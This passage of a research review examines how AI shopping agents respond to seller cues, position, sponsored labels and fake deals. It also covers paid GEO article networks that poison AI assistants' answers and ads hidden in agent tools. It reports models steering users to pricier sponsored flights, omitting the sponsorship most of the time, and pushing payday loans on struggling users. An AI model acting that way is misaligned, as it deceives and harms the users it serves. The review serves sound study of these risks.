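| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
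| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

Six of the conditions that Buecheler and colleagues tested on GPT-4o (five are in the table) won at least 95% of choices at equal price, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Win rates alone would make a serial number look about as persuasive as an expert's recommendation.

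A price-equivalent measures how much a cue influences an agent. Testing calibration also requires knowing what the cue is worth to a buyer. Suppose that half of such headphones are good, and that a good pair is worth $100 more to the user than a bad one. GPT-4o will pay about $17 (12.9%) more for the best-selling model. That is the right amount if the claim raises the probability of a good pair from 0.50 to 0.67, which requires a likelihood ratio of 2. If the true ratio is 1.5, the claim is worth only $10 and GPT-4o overpays. If it is 3, the claim is worth $25 and GPT-4o gives it too little weight. Nobody has measured this ratio for best-seller claims.

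The figures also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the expert-recommended pair 75% of the time at equal price, but would pay only 1.6% more for it. Amazon's small Nova Micro kept choosing products with the strongest best-seller claims at more than double the price. But even without a cue, it picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time at a 10% premium, so it probably wasn't especially susceptible to these claims. Ranking models by price-equivalent would therefore confuse the influence of cues with insensitivity to price.

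How much a cue is worth also depends on the setting. The endorsement in ACES was worth 65–138% of the price, several times more than any cue was worth to GPT-4o on headphones. The models and cues differed, but so did the choices. The products in ACES differ in many ways, while the audit's pairs are nearly identical, so price is an obvious reason to choose between them. The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of cues. Even within the audit, the price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to over 26% across the six pairs, and rewording the question changed the price-equivalents of some strong cues by up to about 8 points.

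### The same facts in different words

The last row of that table is better evidence of a mistake, because its two sentences state the same fact. If nine out of ten buyers keep a pair of headphones, one out of ten returns it. GPT-4o would pay $29 more on a $130 pair for the positive version. No data about headphones could justify that premium. A seller's choice of words can sometimes hint at something, but both versions here give the return rate outright.

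Not every model made this mistake. The positive wording was worth 9.3% to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but nothing to Llama 3.3-70B or to Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. GPT-4o itself showed no preference between "25%" and "1 in 4", or between 4.8 out of 5 and 9.6 out of 10.

It also responded more strongly to relevant endorsements. On a coffee machine, "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%, compared with 1.9% for "Recommended by audio experts".

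Allouah and colleagues tested rewording on a larger scale. They showed a second model the sales shares of eight competing products and had it rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. They tested the agent on the same 200 shuffled pages before and after the change. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

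The change varied a lot across products and agents. It was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and agent. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9 to 24 points, with the largest for a phone cover sold to Gemini. These gains are weaker evidence of miscalibration than the keep-or-return result, because a rewrite may help the buyer by bringing out a real feature that the original description buried.

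### Position and first offers

An agent with no preference for position would choose each of eight identical products in ACES 12.5% of the time. The coefficients imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the product in the second column of the top row 27% of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left 37% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the one in the third column of the top row most often, at 20%. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price.

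The three models favour different columns, and these preferences can't all be right for the same page, although some preference for the top could be sensible because a real shop's ranking tends to put popular products there. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain ranked list with no page layout.

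The order of two browser tabs carries no information about quality, yet in ABxLab most models responded to it when ratings were equal, usually by favouring the product they saw second. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this preference reached 50 points when prices were also equal. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by about 90 points in every condition. These are clear errors. An arbitrary choice between equally good products costs the user nothing, but the same bias can cost money when the favoured product is more expensive. In the price audit, being listed first was worth only 1.0% to GPT-4o and 1.2% to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 14% to GPT-4o mini and at least 80% to Nova Micro.

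Agents that negotiate with businesses have a similar weakness for whoever answers first. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI agents order meals or hire contractors for customers, and other AI agents run the businesses. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the same work, reports how often each model accepted the first of three offers:

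| Model | First offer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 did best, but it still took the first offer 60% of the time when hiring contractors. All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 purchases. If the offers were identical, as the businesses were in a related test of search order, taking the first one did no harm.

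In another experiment in the same market, consumer welfare (the value of satisfied requests minus the prices paid) did fall. With Claude Sonnet 4, it dropped from 1,800 to 600 when Microsoft raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Claude often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted, and it stopped searching too soon. Accepting early offers probably contributed to the drop, but the experiment didn't separate that effect from the effect of poor searching.

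### Is the penalty on sponsored listings right?

In ACES, where no operator had told the agents to favour sponsors, all three models were less likely to choose products tagged as sponsored. For the same product in the same position, the tag reduced a 10% chance of selection to 8.9% with Claude, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini. Based on each model's sensitivity to price, a seller would have to cut the price by 8%, 14% and 11% respectively to offset the tag.

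Allouah and colleagues assigned the sponsored tags at random, so sponsored products in their shop were, on average, as good as the others. In a real market, an agent is right to penalize sponsored products only if weaker products advertise more, which was not the case on Zomato. The agent's choices can't show how large the penalty should be.

The position coefficients point to a different error, which is giving advertisers credit for a place they paid for. Claude adds 1.224 to a product's score for being in the top row and takes back only 0.135 when the place is sponsored. A seller whose product Claude would choose 10% of the time in the bottom row could therefore buy a labelled place in the top row and raise that to 25%. With GPT-4.1 it would reach 20%, and with Gemini 11%. Claude and GPT-4.1 penalise the label but still reward most of what the advertiser paid for. (This assumes that the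 tag has the same effect in both rows, as the fitted model does.)

### When the right answer is known

Some experiments build in a correct choice so that researchers can count mistakes. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight listings, identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose the higher-rated listing 72% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 29% of the time. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma used the lowest unit price as the right answer in a study reported by Nordqvist (2026) in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*. Eight models found the lowest unit price less often when their instructions were vague and looking up product details had a cost. These are failures of attention or effort, and no seller had misled the agents.

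Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, came closer to testing trust. They gave models a shopper's request and a handful of products. One product met every requirement, and each of the others missed one. The researchers then added a cue to one of the worse products. The table shows how often each model chose the right product before and after this change.

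| Cue on a worse product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands sold | 86.5% → 62.5% | 84.0% → 55.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71.0% |
| Made-up top brand | 86.5% → 76.5% | 93.5% → 84.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 84.0% |
| Flash sale or low stock | 86.5% → 84.0% | 72.0% → 72.5% | 86.0% → 68.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% |

Claims of high sales made every model more likely to pick a product that didn't meet the user's request. Judged against the request, this is harm, but the missing requirement could be minor, such as a preferred brand, and some users would give that up for a proven product. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without any cue varied from 72% to 94% between tests.

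The cues mainly affected choices between options that were close in quality. When Tang and colleagues made the best candidate better on two criteria instead of one in a hiring version of the task, no cue lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than half a point. A shopping agent may likewise reject a boastful listing for a clearly worse product but still pick slightly worse products in many close decisions.

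In Magentic Marketplace, some restaurants falsely claimed to be in the Michelin Guide, or invented reviews and thousands of satisfied customers. The assistants' task was to fill the order at the lowest price, so they lost nothing by ignoring such claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored them, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly unaffected. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B made more payments to the businesses that lied. Bansal and colleagues also list GPT-4o among the models that false credentials and popularity claims could sway, but Microsoft, describing the same experiment, attributes that weakness specifically to the two small open models. In a 2026 follow-up, Microsoft found that agents resisted obvious pressure tactics but fell for whimsical ones.

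Other tests suggest that ordinary sales tactics work unevenly. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research*, tried eight common promotions on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models much as they influence people. Scarcity claims and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects. This fits the price audit, where scarcity was worth at most 2% to any model with a usable result, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the scarce product.

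Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If the runs were split evenly, the other eight models bought it about 42% of the time on average. Manic writes a trade-press column, and the result is better evidence of how models respond to one planted deal than of how often agents meet fraud in real shops. A low score doesn't by itself show good judgment, because an agent that turned down every discount would never buy a fake deal but would also miss every genuine bargain. A test of calibration therefore also has to count the real deals that each model accepts.

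### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would need real products with quality measurements made independently of the sellers, and would need to record the agent's stated probability for each claim as well as its final choice. Battery life is a good place to start, because researchers could give an agent the makers' pages and compare its estimates with the hours that SoundGuys measured. The products would have to be tested after the model's training ended, since earlier results might be in its training data.

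Testing cues requires a different design, in which researchers leave each badge on the products that earned or bought it and randomise only whether the agent sees it. Suppose that 60% of the headphones with a best-seller badge turn out to be good, compared with 50% of those with the same rating and price but no badge. Seeing the badge should then raise the agent's belief that the headphones are good by 10 points. A rise of 25 points would mean the agent trusts the badge too much, and a rise of 2 would mean it trusts the badge too little. Sahni and Nair's Zomato experiment used this approach with people. The same comparison for sponsored listings would show whether agents are right to mark them down.

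Such a study would need far more products than earlier studies have used. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 products in each group. Buecheler and colleagues collected 113,472 answers but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories.

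## Audits of deployed assistants

An auditor puts buyers' questions to real assistants, records what they cite and recommend, and tries to find out who wrote the pages they relied on. This is more realistic than a test in a simulated shop because sellers and the people they hire, rather than researchers, decide which claims the assistant sees. But the auditor can't assign claims at random, which makes it much harder to show that a page changed an answer.

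### The trade in AI answers

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced generative engine optimization (GEO) in an academic paper posted in 2023 and published in 2024. They added quotations, statistics and citations to web pages, among other changes, and measured how prominent each page became in an AI system's answer. Chen and Chen (2025) report in *Generative Engine Optimization* that these methods raised visibility by up to 40%, with particularly strong gains for sites that ranked low in search. A seller can achieve that gain honestly by adding a real statistic, which helps the reader, but a measure of visibility doesn't account for whether the statistic is real or invented.

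Agencies now sell placement as well as rewriting. *GEOHunter* describes vendors in China that write promotional articles for paying clients and publish them through accounts they control, on platforms that AI assistants search. In March 2026 a Chinese newspaper reported on such vendors under the headline "Poisoning an AI model for 9.9 yuan" (less than $2). The business resembles the trade in fake customer reviews, except that these articles can influence an assistant's answers even if no person reads them.

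### From two paid articles to 466,357

No list of a vendor's accounts exists, so the researchers behind GEOHunter had to find them:

1. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a company that didn't exist. The two accounts that published the articles were their starting points.
2. They collected the other articles on each account and had a language model pick out the names of the clients being promoted.
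3. They searched three platforms (Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai) for those names, which led them to more accounts.
4. They counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed a sign of coordination. It could promote at least two clients, share a title with another account promoting the same client, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
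5. They repeated the process with the new accounts until searches turned up few others.

This produced 3,755 accounts. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them in detail and classed 466,357 of their articles as paid placements.

Both numbers are inferences, because the only articles known to be paid for are the two the researchers ordered. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. The researchers classified the rest using the title format, a text classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels for 89% of 153 sampled articles.

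The account rule's reported precision of 92% is little evidence that it can recognise an ordinary account. An annotator judged that 65 of 72 sampled accounts belonged to the network and 7 didn't. The rule accepted 60 of the 65, but also 5 of the 7. Accepting all 72 would have given a precision of 90%. The researchers also estimate that they found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts their method could reach, so the true size of the network could be well above or below their count.

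The evidence of coordination is stronger. One title template for top ten lists of anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms regularly published the same titles, with the second account typically posting 32 minutes after the first. Many accounts had names like those of news outlets, but the median account on Bilibili had nine followers.

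Among the network's clients that aren't nationally known brands, 96% of placements promoted everyday goods and services, including health products (17%) and financial services (14%), where bad advice can be harmful.

On the main Bilibili accounts, listicles, which rank products in a category, grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Most of this growth came from accounts that joined in 2025, which published half of that year's placements, 79% of them as listicles. Half of the listicle titles from 2026 repeat the buyer's keyword, which probably helps, because models in laboratory tests preferred passages that closely matched the question.

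Assistants outside China also cite listicles. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* found that listicles made up 35.7% of citations to articles and similar content, and about a fifth of all citations. Those figures don't show how many of the listicles sellers paid for.

### How much of it do assistants cite?

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine categories that the network targets. They then checked 1,580 cited pages against the network at three levels:

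- **Strict:** a network account wrote the page. This gives 4.5% of the pages.
- **Extended:** the strict pages, plus those whose title closely matches a network article for the same client or whose byline names a network account. This gives 7.2%, and catches copies on other sites.
- **Broad:** all of those, plus any page that names the client. This gives 20%, but it includes genuine news and reviews.

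In a second test, they chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked each assistant one question about each client's category, three times. They recorded how often the answers named the client and how often they named a leading brand outside the network. The table combines the two tests.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Names the client | Names the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
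| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | not scored | not scored |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

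The strict figure mostly reflects one company, Baidu. Its assistant, Wenxin, cited about 60 of the roughly 70 pages that network accounts wrote, largely because it draws heavily on Baijiahao, which Baidu also owns. For the other eight assistants together, the strict share is about 1%. They mainly reached the network's articles through copies on other sites, which the strict level does not count.

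The researchers took their questions from the titles of the network's own articles, so none of these shares represents Chinese AI answers in general. For ChatGPT, the researchers used APIs running GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, so that row is weak evidence about ChatGPT today.

### Did the placements cause the mentions?

Across the eight scored assistants, answers named the clients 52% of the time and the category leaders 68% of the time. These figures don't establish that a little-known brand can draw nearly level with a market leader by buying placements, because there is no comparison with similar brands that bought none. If the assistants named those brands 50% of the time, the campaigns would have achieved almost nothing. The gap between clients and leaders could also be due to chance, because the test used only 14 questions.

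The link between citations and mentions looks more convincing at first. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that named it, and 15% of the time when they didn't. But a brand's fame could produce both the citation and the mention. Suppose half of the clients are well known and half are obscure, and that no page affects any answer:

| Type of client | Answers that cite a page naming it | Answers that name it |
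|---|---|---|
| Well known | 90% | 75% |
| Obscure | 25% | 5% |

Answers that cite a page about the client would then name the client 60% of the time, and other answers would do so 13% of the time. This nearly matches the observed pattern, even though the pages would have no influence on the answers.

Some other results also count against a simple effect of placements. Assistants named clients with more placements no more often than those with fewer, both in this test and in a separate one with 40 clients. The product category mattered far more. In five categories, including exam preparation, assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers, while in four, including cat food, they did so in at most 17%. Placements may still work if a few well-placed articles are enough and the total matters little. Obscure brands may also buy more articles because they need them more, which could hide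 an effect.

An unusual claim is easier to trace than a brand name. Network accounts had promoted a client, a bicycle maker, as the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". When the researchers asked for a ranking of road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Gemini repeated the claim from a network article. Google AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The researchers could not establish which page first made the claim, but the brand's general fame is unlikely to explain why assistants repeated such an unusual phrase.

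To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to choose at random which of a set of real but obscure products to promote, then compare how often assistants recommend the promoted products and the rest. Real shoppers would see the planted promotions, which is a good reason not to run the experiment at scale.

### A product that did not exist

China's national consumer-rights broadcast came closer to such an experiment on 15 March 2026, when it showed a GEO service that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. Because the product didn't exist, fame can't explain the recommendations, and they were plainly wrong.

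The broadcast is good evidence that planted articles can cause a recommendation, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, because programme makers choose striking cases and viewers don't learn about failed attempts. A fictitious product may also be unusually easy to promote because no page contradicts the claims. Assistants seem to do better when contrary evidence is available. In *GEOHunter*, 19 of 25 answers about the reliability of a stock-advice firm mentioned its regulatory penalty, even though the network had published articles defending the firm.

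Chinese law already required advertising to be identifiable, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this rule to unlabelled articles that promote goods. After the broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, launched a campaign against AI misuse. In September it named malicious GEO marketing as a form of "AI data poisoning".

The number of accounts in the network publishing placements each month didn't fall after the broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its example, but the articles changed. On the main Bilibili accounts, the share of placements whose titles promised a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. In early September the bicycle maker's campaign abruptly moved from rankings to other formats, including articles that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. The move came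 at about the time of the regulator's September bulletin, though the researchers can't link the two. An agent that distrusted ranked lists would have had little protection against the new articles.

### When every seller does it

A seller may have to buy placements just to keep up. Suppose two headphone makers each sell 1,000 pairs through an assistant's recommendations and earn $40 per pair. A GEO campaign costs $10,000. If only one maker runs a campaign, that maker takes 500 sales from the other.

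| | Rival runs no campaign | Rival runs a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Maker runs no campaign | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Maker runs a campaign | $50,000 | $30,000 |

Each maker earns $10,000 more by running a campaign, whatever its rival does. But if both run one, their sales are the same as if neither had, and each earns $30,000 instead of $40,000. Only the agency gains. The user also loses if the articles make the assistant worse at telling the two products apart.

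*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) showed that text planted on web pages could make AI search engines promote one product over its competitors. The paper identifies a prisoner's dilemma: every seller has a reason to plant such text, but as more do, the answers get worse for everyone. Some of the text tested was closer to instructions than to claims, but sellers have the same incentives to publish misleading listicles.

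The dilemma might help explain why clients with more placements did no better in the Chinese audit, since rivals' campaigns could cancel each other out. Nobody has tested this. The example assumes that campaigns only move sales between makers. If GEO helped a good newcomer reach buyers who would otherwise never hear of it, some of the spending would be useful.

### A preference for third parties

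Chen and Chen compared the sources that Google and a search-enabled version of GPT-4o returned for product rankings in August 2025. They sorted sites into "brand" (the seller's own), "social" (such as Reddit and YouTube) and "earned" (independent media, review sites and comparison sites). For consumer electronics in the United States, earned sites made up 92% of the AI system's sources and about 52% of Google's. For cars, the figures were 82% and 45%.

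These authors may have a conflict of interest. They thank ktau.ai, which they call "the leader in Generative Engine Optimization" (GEO), for its support, and conclude that GEO is an "essential managed service". A GEO firm benefits if brands believe that their own websites aren't enough. That is a good reason to discount the advice, but less of a reason to doubt the counts, which other researchers can repeat. The preference also depends on the question. Chen and colleagues found that citations tilt toward company-owned sites when users are ready to buy, whereas Chen and Chen asked for rankings such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10", which review sites are more likely to publish than manufacturers.

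"Third-party" also covers sources with very different interests. In *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, the largest class of source, which received 75.2% of citations, included competitors of the brand under study. Chen and Chen's examples of earned media include NerdWallet, a comparison site that earns money from referrals.

Preferring third parties is sensible in principle, but it also rewards sellers for hiding that praise comes from them. In the first Bayesian example, a seller's praise raised the agent's belief that a pair of headphones was reliable to only 0.52, while a tester's raised it to 0.85. A seller whose praise is mistaken for a tester's gets the larger increase.

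One page in the Chinese audit ranked brands of quercetin, a dietary supplement, and claimed that the promoted brand's "lung-clearing effect" was 87% ahead. An assistant cited the page, which was on Sina Finance, part of a large news portal. Classifying sources by website would probably have counted it as independent media.

### Pages that anyone can edit

If assistants rely on pages where anyone can post, a seller can influence them without publishing its own article. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and combine the results into a long report. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, including product recommendations. User-generated pages, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17–23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in Gemini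 Deep Research.

More surprisingly, the systems often retrieved the same pages for different questions. One system, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. A user who words a question three ways and gets the same answer each time may take the agreement as confirmation, but all three answers could rest on the same video or thread.

Zhang and colleagues warn that someone who adds text to one of these pages could influence reports on a whole topic. After early publicity about their work, a Reddit community on medical supplements realised it was a target and changed how it moderates posts.

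This seems to contradict Chen and Chen, who found almost no social sources in AI answers about consumer electronics, but they tested an older search assistant with different questions. Zhang and colleagues also cite an industry analysis in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity. Both findings can be true, since the most cited site can still have a small share of all citations.

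Retrieving a forum thread can be reasonable, since a thread may be the only place where owners report how a battery performs after two years. The 12.1% and the 17–23% measure how exposed these agents are to planted text, not how much of what they read was false.

### Recommendations of fake shops

Shops are easier to check than opinions, because a site either belongs to the brand it claims to represent or doesn't. In September 2026 the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises these results, which The Verge had reported.

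Podqi sells protection against such sites. Axios (2025) describes the company as an AI-powered platform for protecting intellectual property. Licensing International, a trade association, published an announcement that describes Podqi's service as running "from detection to takedown". Podqi gains if brands worry about fake shops, and it decided which sites to count as risky.

*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this broad count included shops that impersonated brands, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a scammer might later take over. The count also included answers that warned the user about the site. About 9% of all 6,795 answers mentioned a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% advised against it. So about 5% of all answers recommended a site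 that Podqi considered risky.

The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round of the test to 7% in the second, and both rounds took place in September. Podqi published this drop even though it makes the problem look smaller, which is some reason to trust its figures. But such a large change within a month makes the ranking of the three assistants less certain.

The test comes closer to measuring misplaced trust than most audits do. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Questions about international delivery and local websites led to risky sites 16% of the time. The assistants also sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none, an error that better judgment of sources would not prevent.

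Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, so small brands' customers faced the greater risk. An assistant could achieve a low rate of risky recommendations by leaving out genuine small retailers, so a low rate doesn't by itself show good judgment, as with the fake Christmas deals.

### Advertisements inside agents' tools

Agents also get information from tools, such as a shop's product search, without opening a web page. Many connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A tool's reply goes to the language model first, so the user learns that an item is an advertisement only if the model includes that in its answer. ChatGPT's own ads, by contrast, appear separately below the model's answer.

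In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for advertising on 101,363 tool servers that anyone could query in November 2026. They found evidence of it on 579 (0.57%), and 226 of those returned ads during the test. The market is small so far, although they identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents or chatbots.

They checked 6,499 ads for the kinds of disclosure that US and European rules call for:

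| Disclosure | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Names the advertiser | 30.0% |
| States the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Carries an explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Is separate from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Explains why the user is seeing it | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

The researchers use "ad" broadly. Most of the ads they could trace to a server's operator were affiliate links, and the tool might have returned the same products without a commission. An unlabelled affiliate link is less likely to distort the results than a product that someone paid to insert, but it still matters if the commission differs between products.

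About 42% of the links contained an affiliate code, which an agent can read without opening the link. But 65% did not show their destination, mostly because they went through a redirect on the operator's own site, so an agent would have to open them to learn which shop they led to.

The ads often depended on what the user seemed to want. Repeating a query returned almost the same ads, but when the researchers kept the topic and added an intention to buy, many of the ads changed. The amount of disclosure from each tool stayed the same.

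These figures don't measure how many ads agents encounter. They leave out another 159,724 servers that required a login, and they count every open server once, regardless of how many users it had. The researchers also examined only what the tools returned, so they don't know how often a model repeats a label to the user or chooses differently because of it. If agents penalise labelled ads here as they did in the simulated shop, the 9.3% of ads that carry a label will be at a disadvantage to the rest.

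## Agents whose operator is paid by the seller

The company that runs an agent, its operator, can also earn money from a sale. Such an agent might weigh every page about two pairs of headphones correctly, conclude that the first pair suits the user better, and still recommend the second because its maker pays the operator a commission. The user would then face the same problem with the agent that the agent faced with the seller's page, because the agent's operator has a financial interest in what the user buys.

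### How the interest gets in

The most direct way for an operator to promote its sponsors is to name them in the system prompt and ask the model to favour them. The system prompt is the text in which the operator tells the model how to behave, and users normally don't see it.

Even without such an instruction, an operator that tries several versions of its agent and keeps the one that earns most may end up with an agent that prefers high-commission products. The same company often controls both the tool and the commission. Pouryousef and colleagues traced 54% of the ads in agents' tools to the tool's own operator and 4% to outside services or content. They couldn't establish who had inserted the rest.

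An operator can also sell places in the list that the agent reads. In the test shop of *CAVEAT* (2026), the default ranking puts the platform's preferred products first, though an agent can re-sort or filter the results. An agent that doesn't will tend to favour those products even if its instructions don't mention them.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which a platform learned by trial and error how to rank products, while six sellers learned how much to embellish their descriptions and bid for prominence. Consumer surplus, measured as the chosen product's quality minus its price, fell by 27% when only the platform learned and by 37% when both the platform and the sellers did. It rose by 10% when only the sellers learned, because the best sellers had the most money to spend on descriptions. The shopping agent was a formula with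 a strong built-in preference for top positions, and the percentages depend on that assumption. In another test, the sellers' tactics hurt consumers only when the platform ranked products purely by payment.

Finally, the operator's financial interest can affect which questions the agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* gives an example with headphones. Pair B scores 10 on comfort to pair A's 4, A scores 9 to B's 4 on another attribute (say, sound quality), and they tie on battery life. Suppose B's maker is the sponsor, and the user cares most about sound quality and then about comfort. A fair agent would ask her to choose between those two, while a slanted one would ask her to choose between comfort and battery life. She would truthfully answer "comfort", and a recommender given only that answer would pick B, even though A is worth 0.76 to her on the experiment's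 scale and B only 0.53.

In 40 simulated cases, instructing GPT-6 Sol to slant the question this way raised the sponsor's share of recommendations from 40% to 70%. It made 12 recommendations worse and none better. Telling the model only that the platform benefits from the sponsored product changed nothing, so the experiment provides no evidence that a mild incentive produces a slanted question.

### A cheap flight and a sponsored one

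In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a mild incentive affected models' recommendations. They had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested prioritising certain airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could choose between a sponsored one at $1,200–1,500 and a comparable unsponsored one at $500–700.

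Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. On average they did so 64% of the time for users who seemed well off and 49% for users who seemed poor. When the prompt also gave the user's wealth and a commission rate of 1%, 10% or 20%, most models took account of what the price meant to the user but responded less consistently to the size of the commission.

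These results help show how far a user should trust a model in this position, though they don't measure misplaced trust by the models, which could see both prices. Suppose the sponsored flight is the better choice half the time, and that the model always recommends it when it's better and recommends it as often as in the experiment when it's worse.

| Model | Recommended the worse, sponsored flight | User's belief that a recommended sponsored flight is the better one |
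|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0.55 |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 0.78 |

A user can apply this discount only if she knows which flight has a sponsor. In a second experiment, users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time, on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so fact-checking these replies wouldn't have revealed the omissions.

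Leff's travel-blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* describes an experiment in which agents were told to prioritise sponsored flights. A reader fairly objected that the agents had simply followed instructions, and the experiment can't show whether any real travel site gives such instructions. In another test, the prompt asked models to promote payday lenders only when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", so obedience can't explain why every model except Claude Opus 4.5 suggested these expensive loans to users in financial trouble at least 60% of the time.

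The figures for individual models are less reliable than the overall pattern. For example, according to the paper's text, Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the sponsored flight for 28% of poorer users, but a table in the same paper lists 56% with reasoning and 82% without. All of these models are also at least a generation old.

### Asking for a table

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. Only three of the 12 models exceeded 50%, so the finding that most models do wasn't replicated in this group, although the models clearly still recommended the sponsored flight often.

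They then added about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) to the user's message, asking for a neutral comparison table first. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the other two.

A table puts the $600 fare next to the $1,350 one, which makes it hard to argue for the more expensive flight. But the measure counts only recommendations of the sponsored flight, so the drop doesn't show that the models recommended the cheaper flight in the remaining cases. A reply that gives a table and no advice would also count as a success, though it would at least let the user see the price difference.

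The request affects only the agent's answer, so it can't help if the operator has already removed the cheaper flight from the list. It helps less when the important differences are hard to put in a table, such as how comfortable headphones are. The user also has to think of making the request.

### Whom the agent works for

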